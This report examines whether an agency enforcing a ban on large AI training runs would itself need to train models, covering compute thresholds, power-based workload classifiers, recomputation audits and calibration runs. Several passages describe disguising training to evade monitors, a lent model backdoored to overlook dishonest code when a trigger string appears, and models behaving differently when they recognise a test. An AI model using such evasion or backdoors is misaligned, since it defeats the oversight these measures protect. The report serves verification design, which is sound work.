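# Why a monitoring body that bans AI training runs may itself need to train models, and how governments have handled the conflict

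## What a ban on training runs is and where the conflict arises

A ban on large training runs forbids anyone to use more than a fixed amount of computation to create or improve an AI model. Its supporters want to halt, or at least slow, progress towards AI systems that people could not control. They target training because that is when a model gains most of its abilities. Researchers have published draft treaties for such a ban since 2023. A monitoring body, a national or international agency with inspectors and technical staff, would check that companies and governments comply. To do some of this checking, the agency may need to train models itself, perhaps in large runs of the kind it exists to prevent.

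### Training, post-training and inference

The models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output. Training sets the weights. For each example, the computer runs the example through the network, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. This first stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

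Developers then post-train the model, either by training it on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by scoring its answers and reinforcing whatever led to good scores (reinforcement learning). Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone asks for a travel plan, for example, the chips compute an answer without changing the weights.

A ban on training still allows inference, so existing chatbots could keep running. But most chips that run models can also train them, which makes the ban hard to inspect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that favours a halt to AI development. Its *Summary* of verification methods describes how an operator could try to evade the ban by claiming that its chips only do inference, a claim inspectors would have to check.

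The boundary between pre-training and post-training has also become more important since 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A training ban does not restrict that longer computation, and whether it should count post-training is disputed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended counting only pre-training. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the computation, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, and that counting it would require thousands of downstream users to keep re-measuring. Yet they also cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. The European Union's AI Act adds together the computation from all the stages.

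Drafters of an outright ban tend to define training broadly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By that definition, an inspector who fine-tunes an existing model to recognise suspicious power readings has carried out a training run, and whether the ban covers it depends only on the run's size.

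### Why the rules count FLOP

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The total depends on how fast the chips work, how many there are and how long they run. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a common figure in the draft treaties, would take about 5,300 of these chips a week at full speed. It would need more chips or more time in practice, because real chips run well below full speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much.

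The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but, as Scher and colleagues concede, no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. FLOP can serve as a proxy because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. A developer can also estimate a run's total FLOP before it starts, and a cloud provider can check that total without seeing the developer's code.

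The substitute is rough, and a ban relies on it more heavily than academic defenders of FLOP thresholds advise. Heim and Koessler want the thresholds to serve as an initial filter that helps regulators decide which models to examine more closely. The two best-known thresholds worked this way and did not ban any training runs. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers duties to notify regulators and to test and secure the model, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP.

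The other weakness of a fixed compute limit is that it loosens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a limit left at 10²⁴ FLOP would, after three years, permit models as capable as those that take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. Somebody therefore has to keep finding out how capable a model trained within the limit can be.

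### How a training cap works

A training cap usually sorts runs into three bands by compute. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, prohibits systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, allows those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ if the developer follows prescribed safeguards, and does not restrict smaller ones. Scher and colleagues forbid runs above the same upper limit but start supervision at 10²² FLOP and require approval before a supervised run begins. A proposal from the campaign group PauseAI, listed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier proposals, is more permissive, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

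An inspector cannot tell from outside a building how many FLOP a training run has used, so the drafts add rules about hardware, stated in operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses total FLOP to describe a run and FLOP per second to describe what a cluster of chips could do in a given time. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could train more than 20 models of that size in a month. At twenty a month, a site that devoted all its chips to one such model would need about a day and a half, so an inspector who visited every few weeks would arrive too late to stop the run.

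### What the monitoring body does

Owners of large clusters first register their chips with the body, and developers declare any run in the supervised band, with an estimate of its FLOP. Inspectors then check these declarations against what the chips are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Three also include recomputation, in which the body repeats part of a declared job to see whether it gets the same result. MIRI adds a method that doesn't require inspectors to see the developer's code. They classify the work from its power draw and network traffic, after studying sample jobs to learn which patterns indicate permitted work.

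Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for them to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous models come to need less computation. Satellites can reliably identify data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but smaller sites look much like other buildings.

The body also tests finished models, which requires a kind of judgment that older inspectorates often didn't need. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari contrast a chemical weapons inspector, who asks whether a substance is present, with an AI inspector, who has to ask whether a capability is dangerous. MIRI admits that in 2026 models are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. The body also uses the test results for its remaining job, which is to move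 the cap when it turns out too high or too low.

How much skill a regulator needs depends on the rule it enforces. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes six ways of slowing AI companies down and what a regulator would have to observe for each. To enforce a complete pause on research, the regulator must establish that no chips are training or improving models, which it might manage with good meters. To enforce a ceiling on risk, outside assessors must estimate the monthly chance of a catastrophe, which requires people who understand frontier models about as well as their developers do.

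### Three separate questions

The conflict already appears in Miotti's 2023 draft treaty. Article II obliges every state to prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above the cap, for both civilian and military purposes. Under Article VI, a future agency would enforce the treaty, adjust the cap, and research "highly powerful" AI until it understands how to control it. The agency could lift the ban if there were compelling evidence that superintelligence can be built and deployed safely. Gathering that evidence would seem to require at least possessing a system above the cap, and neither article contains an exemption. Article II does not bind the agency directly, because the agency is not a state, but its computers would have to be located in a country that has promised to prohibit such systems.

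Three questions are tangled together here:

1. **Need:** does the body have to train models to do its job?
2. **Coverage:** does the ban legally apply to the body's own runs?
3. **Acceptance:** will other governments, and the companies under inspection, tolerate an exemption?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A body that trains only small classifiers for reading power data, all of them in the free band, needs to train but needs no exception, because the ban does not cover its runs. If a body can do all its testing on models lent by developers, the ban could bind it in full without hindering its work. If the body needs a run above the cap and the treaty contains a carve-out, a written exception that permits one, the run is legal. But a government that thinks the agency's staff favour its rival may still refuse to sign, or may demand the same exception for itself.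 Governments could also spend years tolerating runs that no text clearly permits, because they find the results useful.

Technical work can do least to answer the question of acceptance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each figure was a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

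Daley argues that better AI analysis of monitoring data catches more cheating but also extracts more secrets from the same data, such as the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's computing base. If that is right, a monitoring body that trains a better classifier on a data centre's records gives the owner more reason to withhold them. Daley also writes that "trust the inspector" is "not a security architecture", an objection that applies with more force to an inspector who is exempt from the ban.

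### The position in December 2026

Calls for limits have increased during 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had committed to a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examines these commitments. According to Gan's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that slower progress could give safety research another year or two.

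Members of Congress went further on 23 September, when they presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department to police the industry, while company heads were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day, Miotti (2026) pressed governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* not to wait for another warning shot. World leaders at the UN joined the calls for pacing. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, and asked for practical solutions.

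By early December, the bill had not become law, no state had signed a treaty that caps training, and no monitoring body was enforcing such a cap. Many of the demands are for other kinds of rules. Some would ban a kind of system regardless of how many FLOP were used to train it, and others would limit risk or the share of computing that goes to research. These rules would still need an overseer who can tell what a company's chips are doing and how capable its models are, so they also raise the question of whether the overseer needs to train models itself.

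### What kinds of evidence there are

No ban on AI training runs exists yet, so the evidence comes from proposals, current AI oversight and older bans in other fields. Draft treaties and technical papers show what their authors think a monitoring body must do and how they would word an exception for it. They are weak evidence of whether governments would accept these terms, because no government has yet had to sign such a treaty.

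Public bodies that test AI models today have staff, budgets and computers, so their practice shows what testers find they need to train. But the laws they work under don't cap training, so they have not had to ask for an exemption.

Only the older bans show how governments settled all three questions, sometimes badly, and what happened over the following decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that states inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors in about 47% of cases.

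The comparison has limits. Chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely apply, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so a body legally allowed to train models could still lack the staff to do it. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for nearly every article of their draft, but only as proof that governments can set up such a mechanism, not that it will work.

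## What the monitoring body would need to train, and how much computing it takes

A monitoring body might train models for five purposes: to recognise training from power readings, to repeat part of a run that a developer has declared, to build an investigating model that reads code and documents, to test what a finished model could learn to do, and to find out how capable a model trained at the computing cap would be (calibration). Most of this work takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the runs that a ban targets. The main exceptions are calibration runs, which can exceed the cap, and building a new investigating model as capable as the leading companies' models. Very thorough capability tests can also exceed a limit on post-training.

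### Estimating the size of a run

For a language model with N parameters that trains on D tokens (pieces of words), the usual estimate of the total FLOP, C, is:

C = 6ND

When the model computes its output, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, or four (Rahman and Tajdari, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists it at 3.14 × 10²³.

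Shavit puts the full speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 10¹⁵ operations a second. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary training on H100s ran at 27% to 41% of that speed. The times below assume 40%. The limits come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which sets an approval threshold of 10²² FLOP and a cap of 10²⁴. The treaty also caps post-training at 10²³.

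| Task | Example | FLOP | Time on H100s | Under the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classifier | 10 million parameters, 10⁹ tokens | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1 chip, 2.5 minutes | Free |
| Capability test, light | 70 billion parameters, 10⁸ tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1 chip, 1.2 days | Free |
| Model that reads code | 70 billion parameters, 10⁹ tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 8 chips, 1.5 days | Free |
| Recomputation | 1% of a run at the cap | 10²² | 100 chips, 3 days | On the approval line |
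| Capability test, thorough | 14% of a run at the cap | 1.4 × 10²³ | 100 chips, 41 days | Over the post-training cap |
| Calibration at the cap | 33 billion parameters, 5 × 10¹² tokens | 10²⁴ | 1,000 chips, 29 days | Needs approval |
| Calibration above the cap | 100 billion parameters, 5 × 10¹² tokens | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 chips, 87 days | Banned |
| New frontier-level investigator | A run the size of Grok 4's | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40,000 chips, 1 year | Banned |

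### Recognising training from physical readings

A workload classifier takes readings from a chip or a building and assigns them a label such as "training", "inference" or "other". It can tell these apart because only training includes a backward pass and weight updates. The classifier learns the difference from many correctly labeled recordings, so the monitoring body has to run some training jobs itself or get recordings from somebody who does.

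Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They took readings once a second from nine counters built into the chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which exposes the developer's code or data. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of 400 decision trees. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

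All these jobs took about 117 chip-hours. If every chip had been an H100 at full speed, that would come to 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 4% of the approval threshold. Fitting the forest takes almost no computing. A body that preferred a neural network could train a 10-million-parameter network on 10⁹ tokens of readings with 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. It could do so more than 160,000 times before the total reached the approval threshold.

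An inspector could not rely on the 98.2% figure alone. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that were not training, so it would raise some 300 false alarms in a data centre where 10,000 chips ran only inference. When the researchers disguised training as other work in ways the classifier had not seen, average accuracy fell to between 92% and 95%, and to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. Classifiers trained on one data-centre chip scored above 90% on others, but those trained on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A monitoring body would therefore have to collect new recordings as new chips came out.

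The operator's own software reads these counters, so the operator could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and classified them with 97% accuracy. The recordings of training add up to less than 45 minutes. They then disguised training in four ways and tested whether a classifier trained on three of the disguises could detect the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the other. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the weights update raised that figure to at least 98%. These results come from one chip in a laboratory, and putting a probe on every chip would be a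 large intrusion.

The body might not need to train anything for some of this work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training with a single power meter for the whole building. During training, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results about once a second, and the detector follows this rhythm with a tracking method from sonar that uses no learned model. In simulated power data, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the strongest disguise tested, it caught 87% of runs over a day, and in small-scale tests that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. However, other machinery with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector.

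Neither classifier was trained on data from a large cluster, since Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once. Five minutes of sample training on 10,000 H100s would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, still well below the approval threshold, but the body would need access to that many chips. Recording a developer's declared runs would be easier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think classifying work from power readings is probably too hard when a state is trying to cheat, but could become feasible if inspectors could temporarily see the code and label the readings correctly. The labels may also go out of date. Hardware-level monitoring depends on training and inference leaving different traces, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their designs converge.

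### Repeating part of a declared run

A classifier can establish that chips are training, but not how large the run is or whether the developer described it truthfully. For that, Shavit proposed a check with five steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, its data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals.
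3. An inspector reads the fingerprint from a chip and asks for the transcript that accounts for it.
4. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the earlier one of each pair and repeats the training on the recorded data.
5. If the result is close enough to the later checkpoint, that segment passes.

The developer's secrets would stay on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips with no outside connection that both sides have vetted. Repeating whole training runs is not feasible. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that did so would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

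How many segments are enough? If a fraction f of the segments is false, a random segment is genuine with probability 1 − f, and k independent draws all miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching the cheat is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 10% of the segments are false, repeating 22 randomly chosen segments gives a 90% chance of finding at least one false one. If 1% are false, it takes 230. These figures assume that the inspector may draw the same segment twice. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses the exact formula for draws without duplicates, which gives almost the same answer. If 10 of 200 steps are false and an auditor checks 10, the chance of finding at least one false step is 40.9% instead of 40.1%. The paper also requires the developer to seal the record before the random draw, since a developer who knew what would be checked could falsify everything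 else.

Suppose a developer divides a run at the cap into 10,000 segments of 10²⁰ FLOP each. Repeating 100 of them, or 1% of the run, takes 10²² FLOP and gives the monitoring body a 63% chance of catching a record that is 1% false, or a 95% chance if it is 3% false. To have a 90% chance of catching a record that is 1% false, the body needs to repeat 230 segments, which takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. That total is over the approval threshold if the rules add the repeats together, but each segment is far below the threshold if it counts as its own run.

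The odds depend on how many segments the inspector repeats, not how long they are. If the run were split into ten times as many segments, each a tenth as long, the body could have the same 90% chance for 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. But the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints, and Shavit estimates that each may take terabytes. With fewer checkpoints, the inspector has to start further back and repeat extra steps to reach the ones being checked. Xia and colleagues tried to save work by concentrating on steps with unusual readings. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of falsified setting, but when the developer had skipped updates, which rarely looked unusual, the audit took 38% longer than with random sampling.

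Random sampling can easily miss one way of hiding training that exceeds a cap. A developer could join the beginning of one run to the end of a much longer one, so that only the segment at the joint is false. An inspector who repeated 100 of 10,000 segments would have about a 1% chance of finding it. However, the weights change abruptly at the joint, and measuring the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints takes little computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends running tests that need little computing on all segments and repeating a sample of them.

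Choi and colleagues developed tests of this kind and tried them on language models of up to a billion parameters. A model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, so an inspector can run each checkpoint on a few of the examples that the developer claims to have used at that point. With 1% of the data, the tests took 1.3% as much computing as the original training. They run the model without training it, so they would not count towards a training cap. They can reveal that a developer skipped training it had declared, but not that it added undeclared data. Only repeating the segment can show that.

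#### Why an honest repeat may not match

Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips group long sums differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that comes out as 0 on an Nvidia L40S chip and as 0.0020 on an Nvidia A100. In *EigenAI*'s (2026) inference tests, outputs always matched between chips of the same type and never matched between an A100 and an H100. In training, each small difference carries over into the next step, so a whole run has no single correct result. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that a few steps from a known starting point can still be repeated almost exactly.

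The inspector can allow for the differences. Choi and colleagues divide the gap between the repeated and recorded weights by the average distance the weights moved during the segment, and pass the segment if the ratio is small. *OVIG* (2026) also expects small gaps between honest repeats. The tolerance is difficult to set because a loose one lets small falsifications through and a strict one fails honest developers.

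The developer can instead remove the numerical differences between chips. *Verde* (2025) describes software that makes every chip do its arithmetic in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues used this kind of software to train a model of 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can now repeat any step of the run on other hardware, even a home computer, and get exactly the same numbers. The run took 48 H100s about a month and cost roughly five times as much as ordinary training. It used about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so making a run at the cap exactly repeatable would mean doing this at about 260 times the scale. Xia and colleagues also repeated 2,100 steps exactly on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but these were short fine-tuning jobs.

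Reinforcement learning is a harder gap to close. Choi and colleagues' method stops a developer from tailoring the data to a false record by deriving the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data during training, so there is no complete dataset to fingerprint in advance. This was a modest limitation in 2023, but so much progress now comes from post-training that the method leaves out some of the runs a monitoring body would most want to check.

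Recomputation also cannot find a run that nobody declared. Baker and colleagues pair it with compute accounting, in which inspectors add up the chip time of all the verified jobs and compare the total with the time the developer's chips had available. If little time is left over, those chips could not have done a large secret run. A developer might declare work it never did to account for the hours spent on a secret run, which gives inspectors another reason to repeat some of the declared work.

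Even frequent repeats would need few chips. If developers made 50 runs at the cap each year and the body repeated 1% of each, the total would be 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 40 H100s working all year. The body would need the same types of chip as the developers, unless everyone adopted the slower, exact software. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the body's computing further, in which the developer repeats the chosen segment on its own chips, saving more checkpoints, and the inspector repeats only a small piece of it.

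### A model that reads code and documents

Repeating a segment proves little if the developer's program is designed to deceive. The code might, for example, include calculations that only inflate the declared amount of work. Baker and colleagues list several ways to check code and data, including having a capable AI model read both and report anything suspicious. Such a model could also go through far more training records than human staff could.

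Using AI for verification might also ease the conflict over secrets. Daley objected that better analysis of monitoring data reveals more about a laboratory's work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that an AI agent could one day examine confidential material inside a secure environment and pass on only its conclusion, which no human inspector can guarantee. Both sides would have to trust the agent. Scher and Thiergart also say that AI-based verification of this kind depends on favourable advances in the technology.

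The body would probably fine-tune an existing model on examples of honest and dishonest code. For a model of 70 billion parameters and 10⁹ tokens (roughly 750 million words), the 6ND formula gives 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in a day and a half. The body could use 24 times as much data before it needed approval, and about 240 times as much before it reached the post-training cap. Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster, because the model also has to generate the answers it learns from, which 6ND doesn't count.

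The body would need the most computing if it could not find a good enough model to start from. A developer can use its best system to write the code under inspection, and a weaker model inspecting that code may miss what it conceals. Governments might also refuse to rely on a model built by one of the inspected companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that training a model on the scale of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B takes about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times the cap. Training one on the scale of Grok 4 would take 500 times the cap.

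The investigator would need protection from theft whatever its size, because a developer with a copy could keep revising a dishonest program until it passed the investigator's checks. Baker and colleagues note this problem and propose running the investigator on the same kind of secure cluster that protects the developer's secrets.

### Fine-tuning during capability tests

When the body tests a finished model, it needs to know what the model could do if misused, as well as how it behaves during the test. A model may fail a test that it would pass after a little extra training, and Choi and colleagues warn that outside tests can miss abilities that a developer has hidden. Shavit includes fine-tuning a model on a particular task among the ways to measure its capabilities. Because fine-tuning is a form of training, each such test counts as a training run.

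A light test, such as fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 10⁸ tokens, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the body could run more than 200 of them before their combined computing reached the approval threshold.

The tester would need more computing to match the effort of a determined developer. Heim and Koessler gave 1% of training compute as the usual share for fine-tuning, which is 10²² FLOP for a model trained at the cap. Their largest case, 14%, would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and exceed the post-training cap. Big models that companies trained before any ban would need more. For a training run the size of Grok 4's, even 1% is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 50 times the post-training cap.

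Tests that stay within a legal limit on post-training would show what a law-abiding user can get out of a model, but not what a thief or a hostile government could get out of it with more compute. The monitoring body has most reason to worry about thieves and hostile governments. A tester might still reasonably stop at the legal limit, because it restricts violators too.

### Calibration runs

Scher and colleagues write that they set the cap low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. A monitoring body could get better evidence by training models of known size with the best available methods and testing what they can do.

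The monitoring body could start with training runs well below the cap. Runs of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP would take 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total, and the body could extend the trend to the cap of 10²⁴. A model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, so it is easy to extrapolate. The practical abilities that the cap is supposed to limit change less smoothly, and Shavit wrote in 2023 that such extrapolations could not yet reliably predict them. A run at the cap would remove the need to extrapolate. It would take 1,000 H100s about a month, and the draft treaty would allow it with approval.

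The body may also have reason to train a model above the cap. If training methods continue to improve threefold a year, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods shows roughly what developers will be able to do within the cap in a year's time. Without such a run, the body would find out that the cap was too high only after somebody had legally trained a dangerous model. Shavit's sampling scheme for inspections guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, and he argues that smaller violations may matter little because extra compute brings diminishing returns. The body could use the same run to test this argument by measuring how much more capable a model becomes when it is trained above the cap.

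At 40% of full speed, the run would take about 2.1 million chip-hours, or 87 days on 1,000 H100s and 29 days on 3,000. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000, so buying 3,000 would cost around $94 million. Renting for a single run would cost much less: $4 million to $6 million if an H100 costs $2 to $3 an hour, before staff, data and failed attempts. New teams should expect some failures. Donaghy and colleagues ran into one instability after about 2,000 training steps and another at around 25,000, and had to change their design to fix them.

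The argument for such a run weakens if the ban also restricts research into better training methods, as Scher and colleagues propose, because the cap would then loosen more slowly. It also weakens because models of about this size already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Testing it shows what that much compute could achieve with the methods of its time, but not with newer ones.

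A calibration run above the cap would also leave the body holding the kind of model the ban was meant to prevent. As Shavit notes, once a model exists, people can copy its weights without detection and run it on consumer hardware. The body would have to guard the weights for as long as it kept them, and other governments would have to believe that it had not made a copy.

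## Whether existing or borrowed models would do instead

A monitoring body that trained nothing would hold no dangerous weights of its own and would need no exception from the ban. It could try to rely on models trained before the ban, models lent by companies or governments, results from the training runs that developers declare, and experts placed inside the companies. Together these could replace the body's largest training run and most of its calibration work, but not recomputation, because repeating part of a training run is itself training.

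### Models finished before the ban

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits new training above the cap but lets people keep using existing models. Two models whose training exceeded the cap, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, have weights that anyone can download. The body could therefore start work with a model larger than any that developers would at first be allowed to train.

Such a model would be most useful for reading code and training records. Staff could put instructions, examples of dishonest code and technical manuals into the prompt, and the model would use them without any change to its weights. Fine-tuning would probably make it more reliable, and a modest amount of it needs no approval under the draft.

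An old model loses its advantage as training methods improve. If the FLOP needed for a given ability keep falling threefold a year, developers working at the cap can match a model that took m times the cap after t years:

t = ln m / ln 3

For gpt-oss-120B, m is 5 and t is about a year and a half. For Grok 4, m is 500 and t is more than five and a half years. Both models date from the middle of 2025, so developers could legally match gpt-oss-120B in early 2027 but Grok 4 only in about 2031. Limits on research would delay both dates. However, a dishonest developer can also write deceptive code with a model from before the ban, and would choose the best one available. To keep up, the monitoring body would need a model of the same quality, but companies generally don't publish the weights of their strongest models.

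Old models help less with the body's other tasks. Old workload classifiers may fail on new chips, and old language models reflect earlier training methods, while the body has to set the cap for current methods.

### Models lent by companies or governments

Companies already lend their models for testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how, in those months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal systems, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer. A monitoring body has to borrow a model to test it, so lending is enough for capability tests that require no fine-tuning.

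Borrowing one company's model to inspect another company is harder. If the model stays on its owner's servers, the owner may be able to see what inspectors type into it, including a competitor's code. If the owner hands over the weights, the body has to guard them. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename. These measures mainly address leaks through conversation and computer systems. A body holding the weights of a frontier model would also have to keep out foreign intelligence services, so it would face the same security problem as if it had trained the model itself.

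The lender could also train the model to report dishonest code except when a particular string of text appears in the file, and then put that string in its own files. A string of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 6 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need almost 200 years to try them all. Scher and colleagues consider the inner workings of today's models effectively opaque, so examining them offers no guarantee of finding the string either. Even without sabotage, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found this in joint work with OpenAI, cited in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

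Rival governments could reduce the danger by each supplying a model. If an American and a Chinese model both read every file, and human inspectors follow up whatever either one flags, tampering with the Chinese model would not hide a Chinese violation from the American one. The draft treaty already supports separate verification by the two countries. But the check on each country would be only as good as its rival's model. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused, so American developers might be checked by the weaker model. Using two models would also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 3% of honest files, together they could flag up to 6%.

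A body that relies on lent models also has to stay on good terms with the lenders. In METR's exercise, any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR admits that its need for good relations affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it disputed, but it stands by its conclusions. METR says that donations pay for its work, but that companies also give it free use of their models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A treaty could remove the threat of withdrawal by making lending compulsory, but a lent model could still contain a hidden trigger.

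### Results from declared runs

Developers would have to declare their larger runs to the body, so it would know how many FLOP each one used. It could then test the finished models and plot their ability against FLOP up to the cap. The results would reflect the methods developers use, which a government team might not know or be able to copy. Inspectors could also record the power draw of these runs to update their workload classifiers.

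It is difficult to separate the effect of more computing from the effect of better methods. If this year's model at 10²⁴ FLOP outperforms last year's at 10²³, the developer may also have used better data or more post-training. METR ran into a similar problem when it measured the pace of progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

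The body could get cleaner data by requiring developers who seek approval to train at the cap to first train smaller models of 10²² and 10²³ FLOP by the same method. This would increase the developer's total computation by 11%, and the body would only have to test the resulting models.

The monitoring body would need to do those tests itself. METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own evaluations of the model. Developers who want a higher cap would also have a reason to keep their best methods out of declared runs, so that models near the cap look harmless. The body's calibration runs would not expose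 this unless its staff also knew those methods.

Declared runs also stop at the cap, so new evidence about larger runs would have to come from violators or from an authorized run. The body could avoid needing such a run by lowering the cap on a schedule. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, cutting the cap by two thirds each year would hold the permitted level of ability roughly constant, and after three years the cap would be 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The body could estimate the rate of improvement from declared runs. If its estimate was too high, it would forbid harmless work, and if too low, it would gradually allow more capable models. Governments worried about superintelligence might well prefer forbidding harmless work to letting their own inspectors train above the cap.

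### Experts inside the companies

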